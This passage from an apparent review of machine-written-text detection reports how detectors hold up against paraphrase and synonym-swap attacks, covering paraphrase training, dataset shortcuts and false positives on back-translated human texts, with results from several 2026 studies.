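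Those averages make the attacks look more damaging than they were for good detectors. The average without any attack was only 69.5%, because some entries were poor. One detector from the company Leidos caught 99.4% of unaltered machine texts, 96.3% of paraphrased ones and 99.1% of those with synonym swaps. A detector from another company, Pangram, caught 99.3%, 91.6% and 96.2% on the same three sets. Pangram's team had retrained it on the machine-written training texts it got most wrong, along with matching human texts.

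The data may have made the task easier than detecting machine-written text in real use. The human recipes never had numbered steps, for example, while the machine-written ones always did. When the organisers removed the most obvious clues of this kind, a RoBERTa detector's score fell from 92.67 to 89.67.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, measured the effect of paraphrase training more directly. Their classifier has four labels: written by a person, lightly edited by AI, heavily reworked by AI, and written entirely by AI. They paraphrased the texts in the three AI categories once or twice with DIPPER, a published paraphrasing model, and kept the original labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on news articles for which GPT-4o did the AI editing and writing. The second and third test sets also include all the texts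 from the row above.

| Test texts | Trained without paraphrases | Trained on one round | Trained on one and two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.05 | 98.61 | 96.38 |
| With one round of paraphrase added | 76.95 | 94.75 | 93.96 |
| With a second round added | 66.52 | 93.21 | 92.44 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-5.1 | 62.12 | 86.91 | 87.19 |

Classifiers trained on one round of paraphrasing stayed accurate on every test set, and adding a second round helped little or not at all. Without the unaltered texts, accuracy on the once-paraphrased articles works out to about 49% before paraphrase training and 90% after it. Accuracy also improved on paraphrases by GPT-5.1, which was not used in training. When Claude had done the editing and writing, accuracy on these paraphrases rose from 49% to 81%.

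Training on a quarter of the single-round paraphrases gave most of the benefit, with 90.78% accuracy on the second test set compared with 94.75% when training on all of them.

Zhao and colleagues did not paraphrase the human texts, so the classifier could have learned that texts in DIPPER's style are never labelled "human". That shortcut cannot explain the whole result, because the paraphrased texts have three possible labels, and a classifier that recognised only the style would be right about a third of the time, far below 90%.

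The shortcut may be a more serious problem for detectors with two labels. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on altered human texts as well as altered machine texts. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is chance. When they paraphrased only the machine texts, AUROC rose for five detectors, apparently because the paraphraser had left its own recognisable style. Across all the attacks and two collections of texts, altering only the machine texts raised AUROC in 39 of 162 comparisons. None remained a significant improvement when the human texts were altered in the same way.

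One of the nine, RADAR, is a detector trained against a paraphraser. Its AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956 when only the machine texts were back-translated, but fell to 0.554 when the human texts were too. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, it flagged 37% of the back-translated human texts. RADAR may have learned to treat any machine rewording as a sign of machine authorship, which would be unfair to people who use translation software. Synonym swaps lowered its AUROC by only 0.008.

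Training on more paraphrases does not always improve a detector. Mady and colleagues added filtered paraphrases to the training data and also trained their detector to give a text and its paraphrase similar internal representations. Neither step improved on their best version. They had already trained that version on about 1.5 million texts, including many altered by known attacks, so the new paraphrases may have added little.
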